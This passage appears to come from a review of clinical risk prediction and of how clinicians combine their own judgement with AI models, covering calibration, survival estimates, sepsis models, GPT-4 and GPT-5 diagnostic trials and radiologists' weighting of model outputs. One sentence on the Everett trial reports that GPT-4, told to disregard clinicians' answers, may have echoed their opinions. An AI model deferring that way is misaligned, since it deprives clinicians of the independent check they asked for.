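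Even perfect probabilities can have a low AUC. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people whose predicted risks were exactly right. The AUC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve around 50%, and 0.93 when most were near 0% or 100%. A low AUC may therefore mean that the patients have similar risks rather than that the model is wrong.

Researchers often don't report calibration. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, could confirm a calibration check in only 27 of 172 publications on AI in joint replacement, although some of the 172 describe tools that measure implants or extract text rather than predict risk.

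### Doctors' estimates before and after a test

Clinicians' probabilities can be badly wrong too. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training. The practitioners read short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimate, with the panel's range in brackets.

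| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

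Morgan and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by dividing each practitioner's estimated odds of disease after a test by their estimated odds before it. This *likelihood ratio* measures how much weight the practitioner gave the result. For a negative X-ray the typical ratio was about 0.3, in line with the evidence, so the practitioners' main mistake about pneumonia was their estimate before the test. A doctor who starts with an estimate of 80% and applies the correct ratio still ends at about 57%.

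Practitioners misjudged other tests as well. A positive stress test should roughly double the odds of heart disease, but the typical practitioner multiplied them by 21. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer by at least three quarters, but the typical practitioner didn't lower them at all.

The survey also included a pure arithmetic question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Respondents gave the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, and their median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones.

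After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still give antibiotics for pneumonia. This may be reasonable, because the panel's range of 10–19% includes the threshold of about 13% that Chan and colleagues inferred from radiologists' diagnoses. Answers to a written survey may also differ from decisions about real patients, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that many practitioners don't think in probabilities. Overestimates also occur outside the United States. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors in Istanbul gave estimates that were too high in all six scenarios.

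### Predicting how long patients will live

Oncologists do better at estimating survival, at least on average. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022) asked 33 oncologists to estimate, for each of 222 patients with incurable cancer, the median survival of a group of similar people. If the estimates are right, half the patients should live longer than estimated, and 54% did. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, an earlier study of 102 patients, half lived longer than estimated.

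The individual estimates were much less precise. Only 27% were within a third of the patient's actual survival time, and about half the patients lived between half and twice as long as estimated. An oncologist who expects a median of 12 months can therefore tell a patient that about half of similar people live between 6 and 24 months. The even split is a weak test of accuracy, much like mean calibration, because optimism about some patients can cancel out pessimism about others.

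Doctors and nurses in intensive care ranked patients well by their chance of survival, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* reports AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78 for their predictions of 28-day survival. When they predicted a 0% to 60% chance of survival, the actual rate was about 20 percentage points higher. Such pessimism could be dangerous if it affects whether a doctor continues life support.

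Clinicians can also predict the total number of deaths accurately but often be wrong about which patients will die. In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022) asked 74 oncology clinicians whether a patient's death within three months would surprise them. The clinicians flagged about 14% of cases as possible deaths, and death occurred in 15%, but only 35% of the patients they flagged died in that time. When the researchers set a machine-learning model to catch the same share of deaths, 60% of the patients it flagged died. The model was better at identifying the patients who would die soon, but the study cannot show whose probabilities were better calibrated because the clinicians gave only yes-or-no answers.

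### The same model in another hospital or year

A model's probabilities are based on data from particular patients at a particular time. At another hospital, the disease may be more or less common, and laboratories may measure things differently. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, after each system had tuned the model to its own records.

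The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff, it would catch fewer than 60%, and if Emory used Michigan's, it would get more false alarms. Even with separate cutoffs, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because its alerts could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

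The direction of a calibration error can be hard to guess. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for narrowed heart arteries, built with data from 18 European and American centres where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck (calibration intercept −1.04), even though 44% of patients there had the disease, which might be expected to cause underestimation. Its predictions were also too extreme (calibration slope 0.63).

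An average error can also hide much larger errors for some patients. PREDICT estimates how long women with breast cancer will survive. In *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, the model predicted that 81.6% of the women would be alive after five years, but 74.4% were. The gap was 0.9 percentage points for women with no other illnesses and 34.2 points for those with five or more.

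New treatments can make a model out of date. *Does the SORG Machine-learning Algorithm for Extremity Metastases Generalize* tested a survival model for people whose cancer had spread to their arm or leg bones, using patients from 2016 to 2020. The model overestimated deaths. It wrongly predicted that 38 patients would die, and 84% of them had received newer drugs such as immunotherapy, compared with 55% of the other patients. The newer drugs are a plausible cause, but the researchers selected these 38 because they had survived, so the group was bound to include many patients who responded well to treatment.

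A hospital can often use its own data to correct a model's poor calibration. The simplest correction adjusts the intercept, or the intercept and the slope. This leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't improve the AUC. With enough local patients, the hospital can re-estimate the whole model.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

A clinician who disagrees with a model has to judge who is more likely to be right. This takes a different kind of calibration, between the clinician's confidence and their own accuracy. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measure it from people's probabilities. Someone who gives a 20% chance of pneumonia is 80% confident that the patient does not have it. The calibration score is

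$$C = -\,\big|\text{average confidence} - \text{share of answers that are right}\big|$$

so the best possible score is 0.

In one experiment, 732 people recruited online looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw a model's estimate for half of the photographs. Of the people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

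The model's estimates raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among people with the same accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 1.4 points. People with low accuracy who were well calibrated gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people did worse mainly when the model was right, and underconfident people mainly when it was wrong. Caplin and colleagues randomised access to the model but could not randomise calibration, so some other trait might explain part of the difference. Adjusting for scores on a short intelligence test did not change the result.

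Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, tested whether the pattern found in guessing ages from photographs also appears in medicine. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* uses data from the 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Seeing the model's output raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more, and those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Martin measured each radiologist's accuracy and calibration on different patients from those used to measure the gain, so that an unlucky reading would not count as both low ability and a large gain.

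The evidence on calibration is weaker in the radiology experiment than in the photograph experiment. When Martin analysed its three versions separately, the link between calibration and gain was statistically significant in only one. The link was also not significant when he compared confidence with accuracy in ten bands instead of overall. The estimates were in the same direction each time, but they show an association and do not establish that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them benefit more from a model.

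Such training may be possible. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They then practised with predictions from a neural network that was right 94% of the time, and took a test without it. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the network's yes-or-no answers.

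Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell by about a third. All three groups improved about equally at telling the cells apart, so the group that saw cautious probabilities seems mainly to have learned to avoid extreme ones. The well-calibrated network nearly always gave extreme probabilities. Its accuracy justified them, but they were a poor example for beginners, who were right about 70% of the time. The test came straight after practice, so the effect may not last, and experienced doctors might not learn in the same way.

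## Does a clinician with a model do better than either alone?

Clinicians usually do better with a good model's output than without it, an effect called augmentation. But when the model is more accurate than the clinician, the two together usually do worse than the model alone. Synergy, where the pair does better than either alone, is therefore much less common.

### Pairs and their better partner

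*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each tested people alone, a model alone and the two together. Many did so under several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with a model did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or model alone by 0.23. The 0.64 may be too high, because there were signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies in which the model helped.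 There were no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two alone.

Results varied widely around these averages. In 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks, the pair did better than either partner alone. The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. The pair outperformed people by 0.46 on average when people were better than the model, but fell short of the model by 0.54 when the model was better.

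Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments that used the same design and a model that was right 73% of the time. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer, but the experiments they pooled did not test this directly.

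Part of the pattern follows from the definition of synergy, which requires the combination to do better than the better partner alone. A little useful advice may be enough when that partner is the person. When it is the model, people must correct more of its errors than they add. In the hotel experiment, people with the model made 31 errors per 100 reviews and the model alone made 27, so people added four more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected.

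### How much of this evidence is medical?

Vaccaro and colleagues give no separate result for medicine. Some of their participants were doctors doing tasks such as choosing antidepressants or recognising skin cancer, but others were students or people recruited online. It would therefore be unwise to apply the figure of −0.23 to a hospital, although the reasons behind it could well hold there.

In one of the health-care experiments, clinicians and a model together did better than either alone. Physical therapists reviewed the model's analysis of a patient and corrected individual features, and the model then made the final assessment. This was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the model without their corrections. Like Wittman's scale for patients with schizophrenia, the system used people's observations but combined them with a formula. This division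 of labour was unusual, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied.

Reviews limited to health care seem more favorable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, most of which reported benefits from pairing people with AI. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task. A reported benefit may therefore be augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it, with no evidence that the pair outperformed the model alone.

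A later reanalysis suggests that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback.

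With feedback, a person and a model together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though both figures are compatible with no effect. The difference was larger when the model also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help people only after they have seen how often a plausible one turns out to be wrong.

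The evidence for this is limited. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons and could be due to chance, and none of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less from feedback that is late or unreliable. Clinicians often get feedback of this kind, or none at all.

### Three trials with GPT-4

Most of the experiments in these reviews predate doctors' use of large language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 US physicians in late 2023. All of them could use their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each physician had an hour to work on up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could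 not have seen them in training.

For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these parts without knowing who had written the answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

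The trial does not establish that the physicians saw excellent answers and ignored them. The researchers carefully developed the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, whereas the physicians asked it whatever they liked, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model once at most. Many of them may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of findings, which may favour a model that writes at length. The model's score comes from only three attempts at each case, so the size of its lead is very uncertain.

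Goh's group got a different result for management, the choice of tests and treatments. Management questions often have no single right answer. A doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, but order only repeat scans if the patient has a short time to live. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians answered questions about five written cases between November 2023 and April 2024. The researchers revealed each case in stages, and a panel of experts agreed on how to score the answers.

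Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for physicians with their usual references and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was imprecise, and either could really be better by 7 points or more. Wrong answers lost no marks, which favours people who write more. After the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, the benefit of GPT-4 to physicians fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The two groups of physicians gave answers with similar ratings for potential harm, but those with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case.

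Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked whether a better way for clinicians and a model to work together would help with diagnosis. They reused the six cases and the scoring from the 2024 trial, and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a collaborator. The model analysed each case, listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Seventy clinicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

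The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two workflows. One group saw the model's analysis before answering and scored 85%. The other group scored 75% on their own, then 82% after they saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's final score. But with only 30 answers from the model alone, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

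The overall scores of the two groups did not differ significantly either. However, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that the clinician's answers influenced the model's when the clinician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases where the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% where the model had gone first. Although the model had instructions to disregard the clinician's answers, it may have repeated many clinicians' opinions instead of giving an independent one. Clinicians may also copy more from an analysis they see at the start, which raises their scores as long as the analysis is good.

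The trial had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that saw the model's analysis second, so part of that group's improvement may come from looking at the cases twice. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. But nobody in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and their participants were more experienced with such tools. Only 8% had never used one, while Everett and colleagues put the figure for the earlier trial at 32%.

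All three trials used written cases, so the clinicians had no information that the model lacked, such as impressions from seeing the patient. The trials were therefore poorly suited to detecting synergy between clinician and model.

### Trials with newer models

Clinicians can score higher with a model's help and still score well below the model alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult written cases of kidney disease. Three quarters of the 97 participants were kidney specialists, and most participants were in France. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants without the model were right in 37.2% of cases, and those with it in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1%.

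Poor prompting cannot explain this gap, because participants saw a fixed suggestion rather than prompting the model themselves. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, they corrected their own in only 85 of 178 cases, so clinicians can fail to use a good answer even when they are shown it. The size of the gain is less certain, because the comparison group had no reference sources.

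This trial also shows why a separate control group matters. The assisted group's final accuracy was 32 points higher than that of its own first answers, but only 20 points higher than the control group's. Before seeing the suggestion, the assisted group was right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without the model. Assisted participants may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance.

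The same doubt applies to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 dermatology physicians. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw an answer from a system based on Llama 4, with links to medical sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The system alone was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians had judged the sources, according to counts implied by the published percentages. The physicians' 82.6% covers a somewhat larger set of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that physicians using the system did better than the system alone.

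Other trials found gains over unassisted physicians in harder or more realistic tasks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose rare diseases with internet search alone or with search and a specialised model, RaDaR. Those with RaDaR were 21 percentage points more accurate. This is a large gain over physicians who could search the internet, perhaps because few doctors have seen many rare diseases and it is hard to search for a disease one has not thought of.

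*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened to consultations and suggested diagnoses and questions. The assistant used GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5. Thirteen family doctors questioned patients played by a language model with a voice in 260 consultations, about half of them with the assistant. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors could not use any other reference source, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

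These results do not give a reliable estimate of how much a language model helps. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 but could pool only two for scores that combined diagnosis and management. The average gain was about 5 points, but the range they expected for a new study ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is almost no help in predicting the effect at a particular hospital. In studies that also tested the model alone, the clinician and model together did not always outperform it.

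### Averaging independent estimates

One way to combine a clinician with a model is to let the clinician consult it. Another is to average their separate probability estimates. Berger and colleagues point out that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically in this way.

In an invented example, four patients each have a true risk of 40%. The clinician's estimates are always off by 12 percentage points and the model's by 10, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

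| Patient | Clinician | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 50% | 51% |
| B | 52% | 30% | 41% |
| C | 28% | 50% | 39% |
| D | 28% | 30% | 29% |

For patients B and C, the clinician's and the model's errors go in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. The average of the two estimates is off by only 1 point for each of these patients and by 11 points each for A and D, a mean error of 6 points. It is more accurate than the model alone, even though the clinician is less accurate than the model. If doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 35%, they would treat two of the four patients using either the clinician's or the model's estimates, and three using the average.

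A clinician who consults the model will often choose one of the two estimates instead of averaging them. In this example, choosing at random would give an error between 10 and 12 points. Even always choosing the more accurate estimate would give an error of 10 points, because the model is always slightly closer. Choosing can do better than averaging when one estimate is nearly right and the other is far off, but only if the clinician can tell which estimate is better.

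Averaging works less well when both partners tend to make the same mistakes. If neither is too high or too low overall, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2+2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_m}{4}$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_m$ are the typical sizes of the clinician's and the model's errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. In the example, $\rho$ is 0 and the result is 61, compared with 144 for the clinician and 100 for the model. If $\rho$ were 0.8, the result would be 109, and the model alone would be better. When the errors are independent, averaging improves on the model as long as the clinician's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's.

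It is hard to get independent estimates from a clinician and a model, for instance when a radiologist and a neural network read the same X-ray, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Consultation makes the estimates less independent, because a clinician who has seen the model's estimate may move towards it. Everett and colleagues found that a language model's answer can also move towards the clinician's. A hospital that wanted to average the two estimates would have to record both before either could influence the other.

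Averaging also can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. Suppose a doctor put the chance of pneumonia at 80%, like the typical practitioner in Morgan and colleagues' survey, and an accurate model put it at 35%. The average would be 57.5%, which is much less accurate than the model's estimate. Before averaging, the hospital would have to correct the clinicians' estimates for their usual bias, much as it would recalibrate a model.

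Some decisions, such as whether to operate or wait, cannot be averaged because they have no midpoint, although a hospital can average the probabilities behind them. A simple average also gives the clinician's estimate only half the weight, even when the clinician knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example.

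## How do clinicians weigh a model's estimate against their own?

How far a clinician should move towards a model's estimate depends on how accurate the model is and how much of its evidence the clinician has already used. Radiologists in a large experiment gave the model too little weight for its accuracy, and they also treated its estimate as new evidence when it came from an X-ray they had just read themselves.

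### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read X-rays with the model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Of these, 159 read X-rays from 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice. This design is good for comparing averages, but it cannot show how a particular radiologist's estimate changes when the model's estimate appears. To measure that change, the researchers had the other 68 radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the model.

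The participants had reason to take the model seriously. Before starting, they learned how it worked and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, looked at its output for 50 example patients, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. They knew that it used only the image. About 60% had worked with AI tools before. The researchers offered some of them a $120 bonus that depended on the accuracy of their probabilities, but this did not significantly change the results.

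For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: pale patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest. The panel of experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard.

The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Most of them would therefore have agreed more closely with the experts if they had copied its answers. But a statistical combination of their unaided estimates with the model's reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the model's lacked. The model dates from 2019, so these figures are a poor guide to how current image-reading models compare with radiologists.

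### More information without more accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict, counted as 0% or 100%. The average error was 22 percentage points. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced it by 4%, or roughly one point. The experts had also read the history, and sharing information makes agreement more likely, which may explain part of the reduction.

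Seeing the model's probabilities did not significantly reduce the radiologists' average error, even though the model was more accurate than most of them. They did take the probabilities into account. When the probabilities were on the screen, the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's shrank by 18%, and they spent about 4% longer on each patient.

The average effect is small because gains and losses roughly cancel out. Seeing the model's probability made the radiologists more accurate when it was below 20% and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range, where the model was uncertain.

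The model also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure on their own, and reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is harder to interpret, because someone who gives a very low probability on one reading will often give a less extreme one on the next, even without a model. When the finding really is absent, that change looks like harm from the model. The drop in accuracy when the model's predictions were uncertain does not have this problem, because the researchers grouped those cases by the model's estimate, which is the same in every reading.

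Those losses are the important result, because extra information should never make decisions worse on average for someone who understands it and combines it correctly with what they already know. Such a person could disregard any information that didn't help.

### Measuring the weights

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that economists have used since 1980 to study how people change their minds:

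$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the radiologist's own probability, and $p$ is the probability they give after seeing the model's. $L$ is the likelihood ratio of the model's output, which is how many times more common that output is among patients with the finding than among those without it. The weights $b$ and $d$ measure how strongly the radiologist responds to the model and to their own reading.

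Someone who follows the rules of probability has $b = d = 1$ and multiplies their own odds by the likelihood ratio. A person gives the model too little weight relative to their own judgement if $b$ is smaller than $d$ (*automation neglect*), and too much if $b$ is larger (*automation bias*). The estimates for the radiologists were $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The model then gives an output that is six times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without, and for now suppose that this evidence is independent of the radiologist's. The correct odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, the odds are

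$$0.25^{0.88} \times 6^{0.26} \approx 0.295 \times 1.59 \approx 0.47$$

which is a probability of about 32%. A likelihood ratio of 6 has had the effect of a ratio of about 1.6. If treatment is worthwhile above one third, this radiologist would still not treat a patient who probably has pneumonia.

### Why too little weight does no harm by itself

Underweighting wastes information, but it can't explain why the model made some readings worse. Suppose the radiologist gives their own reading its full weight ($d = 1$) and the model only part of the weight it deserves. The new estimate then always lies between the radiologist's original estimate and the correct one, which in the example means between 20% and 60%.

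If seeing the model's estimate moves the radiologist's own estimate across any treatment threshold, the correct estimate must also lie beyond that threshold, so the change of decision is right. If the radiologist's estimate stops short of the threshold, the decision stays as it would have been without the model, even though the correct estimate would have led to a better decision for some patients. Seeing the model's estimate therefore doesn't make the decision worse for any patient.

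A radiologist who gives the model too much weight, by contrast, can overshoot the correct probability. If the likelihood ratio is 2, someone who starts at 20% should move to 33%. If they respond twice as strongly as they should, as if the ratio were 4, they move to 50%. With a treatment threshold of 40%, they would then treat a patient whom they would rightly have left untreated without the model.

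The argument about underweighting is exact only when $d$ is 1. With the estimated 0.88, an output that carries no information ($L = 1$) would still move the radiologist from 20% to about 23%, which could change a decision if the threshold lay in between. Agarwal and colleagues regard 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the argument to apply. In their simulation, radiologists who only underweighted the model became more accurate with it across the whole range of its predictions. The real radiologists became less accurate when its predictions were uncertain, so they must have been making another mistake as well.

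### Using the same evidence twice

*Signal dependence neglect* is the mistake of treating the model's estimate as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the clinician has already seen. For example, if a pale patch on an X-ray raises both the radiologist's estimate and the model's, a radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent counts the patch twice.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Among patients who get an X-ray, 10% have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint patch and estimates 20%, and the model gives 18%. The model's estimate is well above the usual 10%, so it looks like further evidence of pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 when taken by itself.

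But suppose that when a patch like this one really is pneumonia, the model usually gives a higher figure than 18%. Among patients whose X-rays look this way to the radiologist, an output of 18% is then more common in those without pneumonia than in those with it, and the likelihood ratio is, say, 0.7. The model's estimate should reassure the radiologist slightly:

| | Likelihood ratio used | Final probability |
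|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the model | none | 20% |
| Correct answer, allowing for the shared image | 0.7 | 15% |
| Radiologist who ignores the shared image, with full weights | 2 | 33% |
| Radiologist who ignores it, with the estimated weights | 2 | 26% |

With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends at 26%, which is higher than both their own first estimate and the model's. They should have lowered their estimate. If the threshold for treatment is 25%, the radiologist would have made the right decision alone but makes the wrong one with the model.

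Automation neglect reduces the error in this case, because a radiologist who gave full weight to the misleading ratio would have ended at 33%. Persuading clinicians to trust a model more could therefore make their decisions worse if they still treat its estimate as independent of their own.

Similarly, when the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average estimates were higher with the model than without it. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

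### How strong is the evidence for this explanation?

Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what evidence a radiologist had taken from an image, so they used the probabilities the radiologist gave without the model to represent it. They then used a machine-learning method to estimate how likely the experts were to confirm a finding, given both those probabilities and the model's. This let them calculate the correct likelihood ratio for each case and compare it with the ratio they would get by ignoring that the radiologist and the model read the same image.

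The method assumes that the radiologist's probabilities capture everything that the radiologist and the model both took from the X-ray. To make this more plausible, the researchers used probabilities for several findings in each patient, not just the one in question. Radiologists also give different answers when they read the same image twice, which can make them seem to give too little weight to their own readings. The researchers corrected for this with other radiologists' readings of the same patients.

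They then compared three versions of the equation. The first assumes that radiologists ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the model's. The second assumes that they allow for the overlap but consider each finding separately. The third assumes that they allow for the overlap and also consider the patient's other findings. The first fitted the data much better than the other two, by far more than chance would explain. In all three, $b$ was well below $d$, so each version supports the conclusion that radiologists underweight the model. The size of the underweighting depends on the version, and the estimate of $b$ was 0.53 in the third.

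A further check groups the readings by how the ratio that ignores the shared image compares with the correct ratio. The table shows how much average error changed when radiologists saw the model's output, and how much the researchers estimate it would change for someone who combined the evidence correctly.

| Ratio that ignores the shared image | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with correct use |
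|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction and not too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction but too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Radiologists became more accurate in the group where ignoring the overlap should do no harm, and less accurate in the group where ignoring it should mislead them. When each group is weighted by its share of readings, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

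The equation predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. For the first group, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, compared with the 9.5 observed. Some of the observed change may again come from unusual first readings being followed by more typical ones, because the groups depend partly on what the radiologist said without the model. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

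Radiologists lowered their estimates, on average, when the model was confident that a finding was absent. This rules out the simpler explanation that they raise their estimates in response to the model but refuse to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the model. A radiologist who reasons perfectly but believes the model is much less accurate than it is will also give it too little weight. Few people could work out the correct ratio, since it depends on how often the model gives a particular output among patients whose X-rays look a particular way to that radiologist. Fifty example cases are not nearly enough to learn this.

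Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the model alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the model's output.

### Which radiologists gain?

The estimated weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals differed. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the model.

Clinicians' obvious characteristics reveal little about who will benefit from a model. Agarwal and colleagues cite a secondary analysis of their data, which covers 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the model gave predictions. With the model, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.3. This was substantial for some radiologists, because average errors without the model ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising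 in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who gained, either separately or together.

Radiologists' accuracy without the model did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. The researchers found a strong relationship between the two when they measured both on the same patients, but it disappeared when they measured unaided accuracy on one set of patients and the gain on another. Radiologists who do badly on their unaided readings partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the same patients next time, with or without the model, and that improvement can be mistaken for a gain from the model.

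Martin, who took the same precaution, did find that less accurate radiologists gained more from the model. Martin measured performance by counting correct answers, whereas the earlier analysis used the distance between probabilities. The link between skill and benefit may therefore be real but too weak to show up in every analysis. Either way, a hospital would have little evidence for giving the model only to its junior radiologists on the theory that they need it most. It would learn more from testing each radiologist on a sample of local cases with and without the model.

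Radiologists who were more accurate without the model usually remained more accurate with it. If they had all copied its answers, they would have been equally accurate.

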